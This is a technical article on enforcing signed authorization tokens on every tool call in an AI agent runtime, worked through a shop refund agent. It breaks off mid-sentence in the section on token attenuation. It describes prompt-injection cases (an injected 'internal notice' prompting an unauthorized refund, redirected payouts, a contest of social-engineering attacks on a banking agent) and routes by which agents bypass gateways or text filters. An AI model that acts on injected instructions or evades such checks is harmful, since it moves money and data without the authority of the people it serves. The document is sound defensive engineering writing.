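# Verifying authorization tokens inside an AI agent runtime on every tool call

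## Tool calls, tokens and the places where a check can stand

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading a file or refunding a customer, and ordinary software carries them out. That software, called the agent runtime, also passes messages to the model and reads the actions it proposes. Per-call token verification limits what an agent can do. A verifier inside the runtime checks each proposed action just before execution and allows it only if a token (a signed credential with an expiry time) authorizes it. The approach takes its standards from operating-system research of the 1970s, when designers had to control programs whose behaviour they could not guarantee.

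For example, the runtime of an online shop's support agent might offer the model three tools, which look up orders, refund customers and send email. A customer writes that a kettle from order 4471 arrived cracked, and the shop's order system issues the agent a token, valid for ten minutes, that permits refunds on that order of up to 50 euros in total. Two refunds of 30 euros each would therefore exceed the limit, even though neither does alone. The token gives no authority over other orders, and order lookups and emails need separate authorization.

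### How a tool call becomes an action

The runtime begins by sending the model the customer's message and a list of the tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request for the runtime to carry out:

```json
{"name": "issue_refund",
 "arguments": {"order_id": "4471", "amount_eur": 30}}
```

So far no money has moved. The runtime parses the request and hands it to the dispatcher, the function that starts the tool. A bare dispatcher needs two lines:

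```python
tool = tools_by_name[call["name"]]
result = tool(**call["arguments"])
```

The first line finds the function the model named, and the second runs it with the arguments the model supplied. The function contacts the payment provider with the shop's key, and 30 euros leave the account. The runtime then adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, and the loop continues until the model replies without proposing another call. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) identifies the tool call as the point at which text becomes action. A mistake after that point can be impossible to undo, as with a sent email, whereas a person can ignore a wrong sentence in a chat window.

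Widely used frameworks dispatch calls in much this way. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two general libraries for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment service. All three limit which tools a model can call, but by default none checks whether the argument values are permissible before the tool runs. A schema can reject an amount written as a word, but refunds of 30 euros on order 4471 and 400 euros on order 9920 are equally well formed. The audit covers fixed versions of public code, and developers can add their own checks, so the findings describe defaults, not what any given company runs.

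Many tools run on separate servers outside the runtime. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way for agent runtimes to communicate with these servers. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), monthly downloads of MCP's development kits recently passed 400 million. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page describes the exchange. A client inside the runtime sends a server a `tools/list` request to get its list of tools, and later sends a `tools/call` request with a tool's name and arguments. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the client passes to the model.

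The same page requires servers to validate inputs and control access, and recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation makes the host, the application that contains the clients, responsible for enforcing security policy, but doesn't specify how. Microsoft engineers, presenting the company's Agent Governance Toolkit in 2026, noted that MCP has no built-in point for evaluating policy before a call executes.

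### Verifiers, kernels and tokens

The verifier is the module that checks a token's signature and whether a specific tool call is within the token's limits. In the shop, it takes the token and the request to refund 30 euros on order 4471, and returns "allow" or "deny". It is the decision point, the component that decides whether a call may run. The enforcement point is the component that then stops or releases the call. In the shop, this is the branch in the dispatcher that starts the refund function only after an "allow".

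One machine can decide whether a tool call is allowed while another enforces the decision. Kodathala's aiAuthZ is an authorization gateway on a separate host, and by default it returns a verdict without executing anything, so the runtime has to enforce the verdict. If other code in the runtime starts the refund function without waiting for the verdict, even a correct denial won't stop the refund.

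"Kernel" has two meanings here. An operating system's kernel is the privileged core of the system, and the processor keeps ordinary programs out of it. To open a file, an ordinary program must make a system call. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (Steinder and Franke, 2026) describes the system call as the only legal way to cross that boundary. A runtime kernel is the trusted core of the agent runtime, and tool calls are meant to pass through it. It normally runs as an ordinary program, often with no hardware boundary between it and the tools it starts. Its builders therefore still have to supply protection that readers may assume it has because of the shared name.

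"Token" is just as ambiguous. For a language model, a token is a unit of text such as a word or part of one, and Steinder and Franke count these inference tokens among the resources that agents consume. An authorization token is a credential that its issuer signs with a secret key, so a verifier can detect any later change. A model without that key cannot produce a valid signature, even if the token it writes looks plausible.

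The authorization token descends from the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder defined in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its presenter's right to a named object. Knowing an order number, such as 4471, does not give a caller the right to refund the order. The Model Context Protocol specification makes the same distinction for identifiers that tools return, such as the number of a shopping basket. On a server that authenticates its callers, such an identifier is "a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's authorization on every call.

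### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Suppose the customer's email ends with a line styled as an internal notice, saying that order 9920 is also due a refund of 400 euros. The model reads it in the same stream of text as the shop's instructions and may propose the second refund. This is prompt injection, in which text that a model reads makes it act on an attacker's instructions. The attacker needs no access to the shop's computers, because besides emails the model also reads web pages, documents and the results of earlier tool calls.

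Security engineers call the resulting failure a confused deputy. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own and its user's, and no way to keep them apart when it opened a file. His remedy was to make each request carry the specific authority it relied on.

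A runtime that holds a payment key and takes order numbers from a model is in the same position as the compiler. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the failure using a fixed model output that contained a tool call to redirect a mock merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's normal dispatch executed the call, but a checker with a list of verified accounts refused it before the tool ran.

The shop's token would stop the refund on order 9920 in the same way. It would not stop an injected request for a second refund of 20 euros on order 4471, because that call is within the token's limits. Kodathala similarly concedes that when an injection acts under the current user's authority in aiAuthZ, only that user's limits contain it. The check limits the damage an injection can do but does not detect the injection.

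Many developers begin with an easier measure, a sentence in the model's instructions such as "never refund more than 50 euros". The sentence may make a forbidden call less likely, but if the model proposes one anyway, the dispatcher runs it, so the instruction is not an enforcement point. Such instructions also work unevenly in tests. Microsoft tried 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, on a system protected only by safety instructions in the prompt, and measured a policy violation rate of 26.67%. Kodathala tested 15 models in eight attack scenarios and found refusal rates between 38% and 100%, with the most expensive model refusing only half of the attacks.

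Both tests are small, and the testers were also offering their own controls, so the exact rates deserve little weight. Newer models may well refuse more often, but a perfect score on eight scenarios doesn't guarantee that a model will pass a ninth. A dispatcher that requires an "allow" behaves the same way whatever the model has read.

### The reference monitor and complete mediation

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but it worried that a legitimate user would write programs to get around the controls. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's answer, a reference monitor that checks every reference any program makes to another program, to data or to a device. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, run on every reference, and be small enough to analyze and test completely.

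Anderson gave a reason for each requirement. A check that an attacker can alter is worthless. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must also be tamper-proof and small. If the mechanism is too large to analyse, nobody can know whether it works correctly or runs every time.

On a Honeywell machine of the period, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs relied on the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with that confinement switched off. The supervisor was also too large to serve as the reference monitor, since with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions. For the same reason, the trusted part of an agent runtime has to be a small core rather than the whole runtime with its model clients, user interface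 and plug-ins.

Anderson did allow for a check inside an ordinary program. A database query system could contain its own reference monitor if the monitor checked every reference to the database and users could only run queries, not write general programs. Even then, a hidden "trap door" in the query system or the software beneath it could defeat the check. The support agent with its three narrow tools comes close to this case. If it also had a shell or a code interpreter, it would no longer meet the second condition, because the model could write programs that might reach the payment provider without going through the dispatcher.

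Saltzer and Schroeder expressed the second requirement as complete mediation, the principle that a system must check every access to every object for authority. They applied it to initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also urged scepticism towards any design that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since authority can change in the meantime. If the shop's runtime retries a refund after a crash, the retry therefore needs its own check. Nor can the runtime rely on an "allow" from the first minute in the eleventh, when the token has expired.

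A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, bases access on permission rather than exclusion. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that an error in a list of permitted actions tends to block something legitimate, which people notice quickly, whereas an error in a list of forbidden actions tends to let something through, which may go unnoticed in normal use. A verifier built on this principle refuses any tool call that no token covers, including calls to newly added tools.

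### Five places for a check

A developer can try to control the refund at five places between the model's instructions and the operating system. These places differ in what information is available and what the developer cannot control from there.

| Place | What a check there can see | What it cannot see or stop |
|---|---|---|
| The model's instructions | The whole conversation, including injected text | Any call that the model proposes in spite of them |
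| The agent runtime | Tool name, exact arguments, user, session and token, for built-in and remote tools alike | What a tool does after it starts; calls that reach a tool without passing the dispatcher |
| An external proxy | Requests that the runtime sends through it, with tool name, arguments and attached credentials | Tools built into the runtime; requests that take another route |
| The tool server | Requests to its own tools, and its own records, such as earlier refunds on an order | Calls to other servers; the conversation behind a request |
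| The operating system | System calls by processes on files, network sockets and other objects | The meaning of a call, such as the order number and the amount |

The operating system enforces the strongest boundary but has the least information about refunds. The textbook chapter *Access Control Fundamentals* describes operating system checks as authorizing requests by users and processes to perform operations, such as reading and writing, on files and sockets. Such a check can stop the refund tool from opening a network connection, but it can't distinguish a 30-euro refund from a 400-euro one, because both amounts are sent as bytes over the same connection, usually encrypted.

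By contrast, a tool server such as the payment service can compare a refund request with the original payment. But the request may identify the agent only as the holder of the shop's key, without showing whether the customer or an injected instruction prompted the refund.

An external proxy, also called a gateway, reads the traffic between the agent runtime and the tool server. The July 2026 revision of MCP makes this easier because, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's announcement, every HTTP request now carries the method and the tool name in its headers, and servers reject requests whose headers and body don't match. Servers can also have some arguments copied into headers, but the Model Context Protocol specification excludes arguments of schema type `number`, so a proxy that limits refunds with decimal amounts has to read the body.

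Headers don't help when a tool call never leaves the runtime. Kodathala tested a gateway with two agent runtimes whose built-in shell, file and web tools were still enabled. The model carried out the sensitive action through those tools, so the gateway received no request to check.

A check in the runtime can cover both kinds of tool, but it shares a process with much of the code it is meant to control. Kodathala argues that this rules it out, because a permission system inside a compromised process is compromised too. Mellafe Zuvic holds that the location makes no difference as long as every call with a side effect goes through the check and the model cannot influence the policy. Mellafe Zuvic assumes an attacker who can plant text but cannot modify the framework, the tools or the policy, while Kodathala treats the entire agent process as untrusted. Mellafe Zuvic's assumption is plausible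 for the support agent while its tools only look up orders, issue refunds and send email, but it becomes much harder to defend once a tool can run code or write to the runtime's files.

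## Putting the verifier on the tool execution path

A verifier can stop only the calls that reach it, so most of the integration work is in the runtime around it. The developer first lists every way the runtime can start a tool, routes them all through one dispatcher, and removes the executable code from the tool definitions. The dispatcher then has to call the verifier before each execution, refuse calls to any tool that has no rule, return denials to the model in a form it can use, and record every decision.

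### From many ways to start a tool to one

In the shop's runtime, the list includes the main loop, which starts a refund after the model proposes it. It also includes any retry routine that starts the same refund again after a timeout, any nightly job that resends failed emails, and any separate loop run by a second agent that handles complaints.

Frameworks add entries too. Mellafe Zuvic traced two separate routes in the LangChain family. Classic LangChain looks up the tool that the model named and calls its `run` method, while LangGraph does its own lookup in its `ToolNode` component. A check on one route doesn't cover calls that take the other. Configuration files can also make the list look shorter than it is. Solace's *Configuring Tools* describes four kinds of tool for Solace Agent Mesh, a platform for running agents. One kind is a group of built-in tools that a single declaration enables,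 and every tool in the group needs a rule.

The developer then replaces each entry with a call to the same dispatcher. The retry routine and the nightly job now pass the dispatcher a tool name, arguments and a session, as the main loop does, instead of calling the refund and email functions directly. The nightly job runs without a customer present, so it needs its own token.

In LangChain, any code that holds a tool's description object can still skip the dispatcher, because that object also has the `run` method. Agent OS Kernel, an open-source security layer for agents, prevents this by keeping all execution logic out of its tool definitions. Separately registered providers run the tools, and `kernel.submit()` is the only way to reach them. In the shop, the definition of `issue_refund` would keep its name, description and schema, and the function itself would move into a table inside the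 dispatcher's module. Such a table is private only by convention in Python, so the move would prevent a colleague from bypassing the dispatcher by mistake but wouldn't stop hostile code in the same process.

Mellafe Zuvic's audit found that none of the three code bases checks argument values by default. LangChain usually validates the form of the input and then runs the tool. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and passes the model's arguments to it. If the name is unknown, the framework returns a "tool not found" result to the model but raises no security event. The Stripe Agent Toolkit restricts actions through a fixed list and the scope of a restricted API key, but within those limits it forwards the amount, currency and customer that the model supplied.

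Mellafe Zuvic tested no live service, attacked no production system and claims no CVE (an entry in the public register of software vulnerabilities). The audit also left out the internals of Stripe's remote MCP server, which may add its own checks.

### The dispatcher

With one route left, the check fits into a short function:

```python
def dispatch(call, session):
    try:
        rule = RULES.get(call.name)              # written by the operator
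        token = session.token_for(call.name)     # never read from the call
        if rule is None:
            verdict = Verdict(False, "no_rule", "No rule permits this tool.")
        else:
            args = freeze(rule.schema.parse(call.arguments))
            verdict = verifier.check(token, session.user, call.name, args)
    except Exception:
        verdict = Verdict(False, "check_failed", "The check did not complete.")

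    log.append(session.id, call, verdict)        # allowed or denied
    if verdict.allowed is not True:
        return {"status": "denied", "code": verdict.code,
                "message": verdict.message}

    result = _executors[call.name](**args)       # the only line that runs a tool
    return {"status": "ok", "result": result}
```

When the model proposes a refund of 30 euros on order 4471, the dispatcher finds the rule for `issue_refund`, parses the arguments and passes them to the verifier with the session's token. The verifier checks the call against the token's limits and allows it, the call is logged, and the refund runs. The injected refund of 400 euros on order 9920 also reaches the verifier, which denies it because the token covers a different order. If someone installs a tool for exporting customer records but writes no rule for it, the dispatcher refuses any call to it without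 running the verifier.

`RULES` has to come from the operator. Mellafe Zuvic goes further and requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, even when someone writes the policy offline. Otherwise, an injection that can corrupt a proposed call could also corrupt the limits on that call. Read literally, this requirement excludes a rule file drafted by a coding assistant. A team that uses one anyway should at least keep customers' text out of the assistant's input and have a person approve the file.

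`freeze` makes the parsed arguments unchangeable, so the tool receives the values that the verifier checked. Code that rewrites arguments, for example to convert a currency, has to run before the check. Otherwise, the verifier might approve 30 euros and the tool send a different amount.

The dispatcher treats any result other than an explicit "allow" as a denial, including an error in the check. This guards against a kind of bug that Mellafe Zuvic found in an early prototype of ScopeGate, the checker that accompanies the audit. The prototype accepted a payment whose amount was NaN ("not a number") because a simple comparison with the ceiling did not catch it. The corrected version requires a finite number within the permitted range.

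A denial goes back to the model as an ordinary result, so the conversation can continue. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives each denial a code, such as `oap.limit_exceeded`, and a readable explanation. The support agent can then tell the customer that the refund exceeds its limit and offer to pass the request to a colleague, instead of reporting a vague failure or trying the same call again.

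An attacker can also learn from the explanation for a denial. Mellafe Zuvic tested this by returning ScopeGate's reasons for denial to an attacking model over 40 attempts. ScopeGate denied all 29 unauthorized calls. Of the other attempts, nine were malformed and two were legitimate. ScopeGate also stopped all 48 prepared bypass attempts and denied none of 10 legitimate calls. Mellafe Zuvic designed both ScopeGate and these small tests, so the results are weak evidence about other attackers. A denial message can still be useful without listing the accounts or amounts that would have passed.

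The log entry comes before execution, so a crash during the refund still leaves a record that the dispatcher allowed it. Agent OS Kernel writes exactly one record for every decision, whether it allows or denies the call. Uchibeke's signed records contain the agent, tool, parameters, decision and time. The shop's log should identify the token by a serial number and never contain the token itself, because anyone who can read the log could then use it. An "allowed" entry doesn't prove that the customer received the money, so the runtime needs a second entry with the payment provider's response.

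### Keeping the token away from the model

The order system gives the refund token to the runtime, which stores it in the customer's session record. When the model proposes a refund, the dispatcher identifies the session and gets the token from its record. The token appears in neither the prompt nor the tool's schema, so the model still writes an order number and an amount.

A model can repeat anything in its context. If the token is in the prompt, an injected instruction could make the model copy it into an email, and the recipient could try to use it until it expired. Letting the model supply the token would also let the conversation influence which authority applies. An attacker with a valid token for someone else's order could paste it into a message, and the model might attach it to a call. If the dispatcher instead looks up the token by session, text in the conversation cannot change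 which token the verifier reads.

agent-kernel, a Python library separate from Agent OS Kernel, has this arrangement in its public interface. The program requests a token for a named capability and a principal, meaning the user for whom it acts. It then calls `kernel.invoke()` with the token beside the tool's arguments, not among them. The library verifies the token on each invocation and executes nothing without one. Its documentation warns that version 0.1 is not hardened for real authentication in production.

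The Go package *capability* (2026) attaches the grant to the run's context, an object that Go programs pass along with a request, so the functions in between need no token parameter. Either arrangement works if each run has its own token. A single global variable would be dangerous in a runtime that serves two customers at once, because one customer's token could overwrite the other's between a tool call's proposal and its check.

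The same separation can protect the payment key. *wasm sandbox* documents a design in which the host program sends network requests for an untrusted tool. The host checks each request against an allowlist, adds the credential, sends the request, and scans the response for secrets before passing it to the tool. If the shop's refund function also held no payment key, code that reached the function by another route would have no key for making a payment.

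### Attaching the check through a hook

A team that uses someone else's framework may not want to replace its dispatcher. Many frameworks offer a hook, a point at which they call added code before or after a tool runs. Uchibeke presents the Open Agent Passport, a specification for checking each tool call against a signed credential, and lists where its software attaches:

| Framework | What it is | Hook point | Status |
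|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Agent framework | `before_tool_call` plugin | Production |
| Cursor | Code editor with an agent | `beforeShellExecution` | Production |
| Claude Code | Coding agent | `PreToolUse` hook | Production |
| LangChain | Agent library | `on_tool_start` callback | Production |
| CrewAI | Library for teams of agents | `@before_tool_call` decorator | Production |
| n8n | Workflow tool | Custom node | Beta |
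| A2A Protocol | Protocol for messages between agents | `Message.metadata` extension | Proposed |

These entries don't all offer the same control. Cursor's hook appears from its name to cover shell commands, so an integrator has to find out what covers the editor's other tools. The LangChain entry conflicts with the audit by Mellafe Zuvic, who classifies LangChain's callbacks as a way to observe calls and reports that a callback's return value cannot block one. An adapter might still stop a call by raising an error, if the framework doesn't suppress it. To check, the integrator can register a callback that always denies, propose a harmless call and see whether the tool runs.

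Hooks in other agent software also can't always block a tool call. In agentkit (2026), a Go library for agents, hooks only observe and rewrite, so the documentation tells developers to put security rules in policies. Pimcore's *Tool Security* describes a hook that does block calls. Pimcore, a data management platform, registers the hook on every session it opens with GitHub Copilot's development kit, so nobody has to remember to add it. The hook refuses six tools, including `bash`, whatever the configuration, and then applies an allowlist. But it fires for the kit's built-in tools, so tools that Pimcore adds need separate attention.

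A hook that reliably blocks tool calls still depends on the framework to invoke it. Uchibeke explicitly assumes that the framework does so, and notes that the authorization algorithm alone cannot prove that no call bypasses the check. An attacker who controls the framework can skip the hook.

Uchibeke's evaluation was a public contest run by APort, which Uchibeke founded and which develops the software being tested. Participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. The contest had five difficulty tiers, with a $5,000 prize for the hardest. By March 2026, it had produced 1,151 sessions and 4,437 authorization decisions, including 2,419 denials.

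On the easiest tier, which had a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. The model declined to propose a transfer in 202 attempts, and the check denied 5 of the 586 calls that reached it. On the hardest tier, which had a restrictive policy, none of the 879 attempts succeeded, and all 1,911 decisions were denials. Participants chose their own tiers, so the comparison is observational.

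The 0% is also less informative than it looks. Uchibeke first describes the restrictive policy as granting no capabilities and setting a limit of 0 dollars, but elsewhere as permitting transfers to listed recipients within currency limits. If the policy granted no capabilities, no transfer could have succeeded, whatever anyone typed. But the denial codes don't fully fit that description. The check returned "unknown capability" 1,453 times across all tiers, and the hardest tier had 150 denials for malformed calls, so at least 308 of that tier's 1,911 denials must have had some other reason.

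The contest supports the narrower conclusion that persuading the model, which was often possible, didn't change what the policy allowed. It provides little evidence about whether calls can bypass the hook, since participants mostly tried social engineering rather than attacking the software.

### Attaching the check as middleware

Middleware is a chain of functions between the agent and its tools. Each function receives the proposed call and can refuse it, change it or pass it to the next function. The tool runs only after the last function has passed the call on, so if any function refuses the call, the tool doesn't run, and no other part of the program has to enforce the refusal.

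The Agent Governance Toolkit attaches to Microsoft's own Agent Framework in this way. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes seven packages. The policy engine, Agent OS, evaluates actions before execution against rules written in YAML or the policy languages Rego and Cedar. The other packages handle agents' identities, privilege levels, reliability, compliance reports, plug-ins and reinforcement learning. For other frameworks, the toolkit uses their existing extension points, including LangChain's callback handlers, where the always-deny test is worth running again.

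*Governance at the Speed of Agents* (Siddique, 2026) shows in code how to attach middleware that guards an agent's capabilities. A developer creates a loan agent and passes it a list of tools and a list of middleware, all in the same process. The agent has three tools, for checking credit scores, finding loan rates and approving small loans, but the guard lists only the first two. The model can therefore propose a loan approval that the guard should refuse, because offering a tool and authorizing its use are separate settings.

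The middleware protects only the agent it is attached to. If a developer creates another agent without the `middleware` parameter, that agent's tools run without the check. A team can reduce this risk by creating all agents through one function that always supplies the parameter. The team also has to place functions that rewrite arguments before the verifier in the chain.

Settings can weaken the check too. The toolkit lets an agent declare a plan and then compares its actions with that plan. The "soft-block" setting allows an action outside the plan but lowers the agent's trust score and sends an alert. Siddique's sample code for an agent that can transfer funds uses this setting. Microsoft labels its samples as illustrations, not secure production configurations. For refunds, the shop would need "hard-block", which denies the action.

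### A dispatcher that is the only route

When tool definitions contain no executable code, the dispatcher doesn't depend on anyone to attach a check. If a developer forgets to register a new tool with Agent OS Kernel, the tool doesn't run, whereas the same mistake with a hook or middleware can let the tool run unchecked.

This design requires the most rewriting because existing tools have to move behind the dispatcher. It also covers only calls to registered tools, so if one of those tools is a general shell, the model could still use it to bypass the verifier.

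| Attachment | What it guarantees | What the integrator must still ensure |
|---|---|---|
| Hook | The check runs wherever the framework calls the hook | The framework calls it for every kind of tool and stops the call on a denial, an error or a timeout |
| Middleware chain | On an agent with the middleware, a denial keeps a call in the chain from reaching its tool | Every agent has the middleware, its settings block and don't merely warn, and no code calls a tool directly |
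| Sole dispatcher | A registered tool starts only after an "allow", and an unregistered tool doesn't start | No other code holds the tools' functions or credentials, and no registered tool can run arbitrary programs |

A team can begin with a hook and later move its riskiest tools behind a sole dispatcher. The shop could move refunds first and leave order lookups under the framework's hook for a while, since a mistaken lookup transfers no money.

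### Combining several checks

If the shop wants other checks besides the token, such as a list of permitted tools or a ban on refunds during an audit, the dispatcher needs a way to combine their results. fak's *The Policy Runs Inside the Kernel* describes a runtime kernel, written in Go, that sends each tool call through one function, `Kernel.Syscall`, where a ranked chain of small checkers called adjudicators examines it. Each adjudicator can allow the call, deny it or defer to the others, and the kernel applies the most restrictive verdict.

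Suppose the tool list allows `issue_refund`, the token verifier denies it because the amount is too high, and the audit rule defers because no audit is under way. The kernel denies the call. A developer can add another adjudicator without changing the kernel, and it can make the outcome stricter but never looser. The whole decision runs within the same process, and an automated test confirms that it never starts another program. The test does not check whether a tool could start without a verdict.

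Other ways of combining rules make their order matter. The documentation of tkach, a Rust library for agents, criticizes lists in which the last matching rule wins. If the shop first denies refunds above 50 euros and a colleague later adds a general rule that allows refunds, the general rule silently allows the 400-euro refund again. ToolRegistry, a Python library, uses the first matching rule instead. That removes this fault, but a broad permission near the top can override a specific ban further down.

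fak's documentation is frank about what the chain doesn't cover. Its firm guarantee concerns tool names: a tool that is not on the list doesn't run, whatever the model has read. If the list includes the command-line tool `Bash`, the guarantee by itself doesn't distinguish a harmless command from one that deletes files. fak's *Security visual* shows additional rules that compare the command with text patterns and block, for instance, `sudo` and `git push`. An attacker can reword a command to evade such patterns, as fak's developers acknowledge, and they advise keeping irreversible tools off the list. They plan permissions that restrict paths, hosts and amounts directly but have not yet released them.

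A list of tool names can't distinguish the shop's 30-euro refund from its 400-euro refund, because both use the same tool. A token verifier could enforce the missing limit as another adjudicator in the chain. It compares the order number and the amount as values, so there is no text pattern to evade.

### The default for an unlisted tool

Developers add tools more often than they revise security rules, so eventually an agent calls a tool that no rule covers. A code sample in *Defense in Depth*, from OpenFang, an open-source system for running agents, wrongly allows such calls. The sample matches five tool names, such as `file_read` and `shell_exec`, to the capabilities they require, but returns success for any other name. A new tool for changing the shop's payout account would pass this check without any permission.

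Other documentation for the project contradicts the sample. OpenFang's *Capability-Based Security* shows a check that requires a specific grant before any tool runs. An archived copy of OpenFang's security architecture document, which presents its code as taken directly from the source, contains a function with the same name as the sample's. That function checks calls from sandboxed code and returns an error if no grant matches. The permissive version is therefore probably a faulty documentation example, not evidence that OpenFang runs unlisted tools, but it could still do harm if a developer copied it.

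Several other projects document permissive defaults as intended behaviour. ToolRegistry allows every call if no policy exists. In OpenJarvis' *capabilities* module, `default_deny` defaults to false. If the developer has written only a list of forbidden tools, Calute allows any tool not on it. The Go package *capability* imposes no limits until the host program supplies a grant, so that a standalone agent works without configuration. Once the host supplies a grant, the package denies by default.

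That convenience is reasonable for a first experiment on a laptop. In production, it becomes a hazard if the policy file fails to load, because the runtime then has no policy and may allow everything. By contrast, Bernstein, a system for running coding agents, treats a tool missing from its registry as having all three of the capabilities it considers dangerous in combination, and refuses. It makes this check before the agent starts, not on each call, so it complements a dispatcher but can't replace one.

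An automated test can protect the default from later changes. fak has one that loads an empty policy and confirms that the kernel denies everything. The shop's version would empty `RULES`, propose a call to each of the three tools with a valid token, and check that all three calls are denied.

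## What the token says and how each call is checked against it

The verifier must allow or deny each proposed refund. To do this, it needs a token with limits that a program can compare with the call. It also needs records of earlier calls, because the token's text doesn't change as the agent spends the budget.

### The token's fields

Agent tokens have no settled standard yet. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, proposes a format to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. The proposal is an individual draft that expires in December 2026, so its details may change. It builds on the JSON Web Token (JWT), a widely used format for signed statements. In that format, the order system could issue the support agent this token:

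```json
{
  "iss": "https://orders.shop.example",
  "jti": "01a11605-2b80-7c31-9d4e-5f60718293a4",
  "iat": 1791370800,
  "exp": 1791371400,
  "cnf": {"jwk": {"kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519",
          "x": "11qYAYKxCrfVS_7TyWQHOg7hcvPapiMlrwIaaPcHURo"}},
  "del_depth": 0,
  "del_max_depth": 1,
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "attenuating_agent_token",
    "tools": {
      "issue_refund": {
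        "order_id": {"constraint_type": "exact", "value": "4471"},
        "amount_eur": {"constraint_type": "range",
                       "min": 0, "min_inclusive": false, "max": 50}
      }
    }
  }],
  "budget_cents": 5000
}
```

The order system signs these fields, together with a header that names the signature algorithm, and attaches the signature.

| Field | Where it stands | Meaning in the shop |
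|---|---|---|
| Issuer | `iss` | The order system, whose public key the verifier already trusts |
| Holder | `cnf` | The agent runtime, identified by its own public key |
| Tool | `issue_refund` | Refunds and nothing else |
| Resource | `order_id` | Order 4471 |
| Argument limits | `amount_eur` | More than 0 and at most 50 euros in one call |
| Budget | `budget_cents` | 50 euros across all calls |
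| Expiry | `exp` | 600 seconds after the time of issue, `iat` |
| Identifier | `jti` | A serial number for the log, the budget and any revocation |

The two remaining numbers, `del_depth` and `del_max_depth`, let the runtime pass on a narrower token, but the recipient can't pass it on again. The amount limit and the budget are both 50 euros, but the amount limit applies to each call separately. Without the budget, the agent could make ten refunds of 50 euros each.

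Niyikiza's draft treats a list of argument limits as complete. If the model adds a `payout_account` argument to the refund, the verifier rejects the call because the token doesn't list it. The verifier also rejects a call that leaves out the amount. But an empty list permits any arguments, so an issuer who forgets the limits on `issue_refund` authorizes refunds of any size on any order.

The shop added the budget field because the draft's tokens don't limit how often an agent can make a permitted call. Under the draft, verifiers ignore top-level fields they don't recognize, so a verifier that implements only the draft would accept the token without enforcing the budget. The shop's verifier therefore has to reject any refund token that lacks the field, and the shop can't rely on other parties' verifiers to enforce the budget.

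Other designs put less in the token. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, whose tokens name the issuer, the holder, the permitted tools, a budget, a maximum delegation depth and an expiry. The protocol's simplest policy profile checks tool, budget, depth and time but has no template for an argument such as an order number. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes tokens that name an agent, session, action, resource and declared purpose, with a budget that counts calls instead of money.

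AgentCap's policy engine examines a call's arguments before it issues a token, but the token doesn't contain them. The gateway later compares the token with the call's agent, action and resource. AgentCap therefore depends on its wrapper, the trusted component that submits calls, to send the same amount and recipient that the policy engine approved. The shop's token includes its argument limits, so the last check still compares a changed amount with a limit.

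### Who can forge, narrow and extend a token

The issuer can protect a token with an HMAC, a checksum that depends on a secret key. The order system computes the checksum, and the verifier recomputes it with the same key. Anyone who can check such a token can therefore also forge one. In the shop, any code that read the verifier's key could forge a token for order 9920.

Macaroons, a format of this kind from 2014, let a holder narrow a token without contacting the issuer. The issuer computes a tag *t*₀ = HMAC(*key*, *token*). To add a condition such as "at most 20 euros", the holder computes *t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, *condition*) and passes on *t*₁ in place of *t*₀. The recipient cannot compute *t*₀ from *t*₁, so it cannot remove the condition. The verifier can recompute both tags from the key.

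An issuer can also sign a JWT with a private key. The verifier then needs only the matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. Editing the amount invalidates the signature, so a holder who wants a narrower token has to ask the issuer for a new one. OAuth, the usual framework for delegated access on the web, supports this exchange, but each delegation requires a network round trip.

A Biscuit token is a series of blocks signed with public-key cryptography, and its holder can narrow what it permits. Each agent that delegates appends a block with further restrictions, written in the logic language Datalog, and cannot remove the earlier blocks. Prakash measured tokens at delegation depths from 0 to 5 and found that they grew from 444 to 2,196 bytes in the Python version and from 520 to 2,448 bytes in the Rust version.

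| Format | Who can forge one | Who can narrow one | How it grows with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC token (macaroon) | Anyone with the shared key, including every verifier | Any holder, by adding a condition | By the text of each condition |
| JWT signed with a private key | Only someone with the issuer's private key | Only the issuer, by issuing a new token | Hardly at all, but it keeps no record of the delegation |
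| Biscuit | Only someone with the private key for the block in question | Any holder, by appending a block | By one block each time, 340 to 420 bytes in Prakash's measurements |

Prakash, whose protocol competes with several of these formats, argues that a holder can't narrow a JWT without breaking the chain of signatures. Niyikiza's draft avoids this by leaving the original JWT intact and adding another, signed by the original's holder, and the verifier receives both. This lets holders narrow JWTs offline, as they can with Biscuit, but each delegation adds a complete token.

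The shop has one issuer and one runtime, so a single JWT is enough until agents start delegating to each other. Prakash's protocol likewise uses a 356-byte JWT for direct calls and a Biscuit token for chains of agents.

### Narrowing a token for another agent

Suppose the support agent hands the kettle case to the complaints agent and wants to let it refund at most 20 euros. The support agent's runtime derives a new token that names the complaints agent's key as holder, and signs it with its own key. Deriving such a token is called attenuation. If *C*(*T*) stands for the set of calls that token *T* permits, the draft requires

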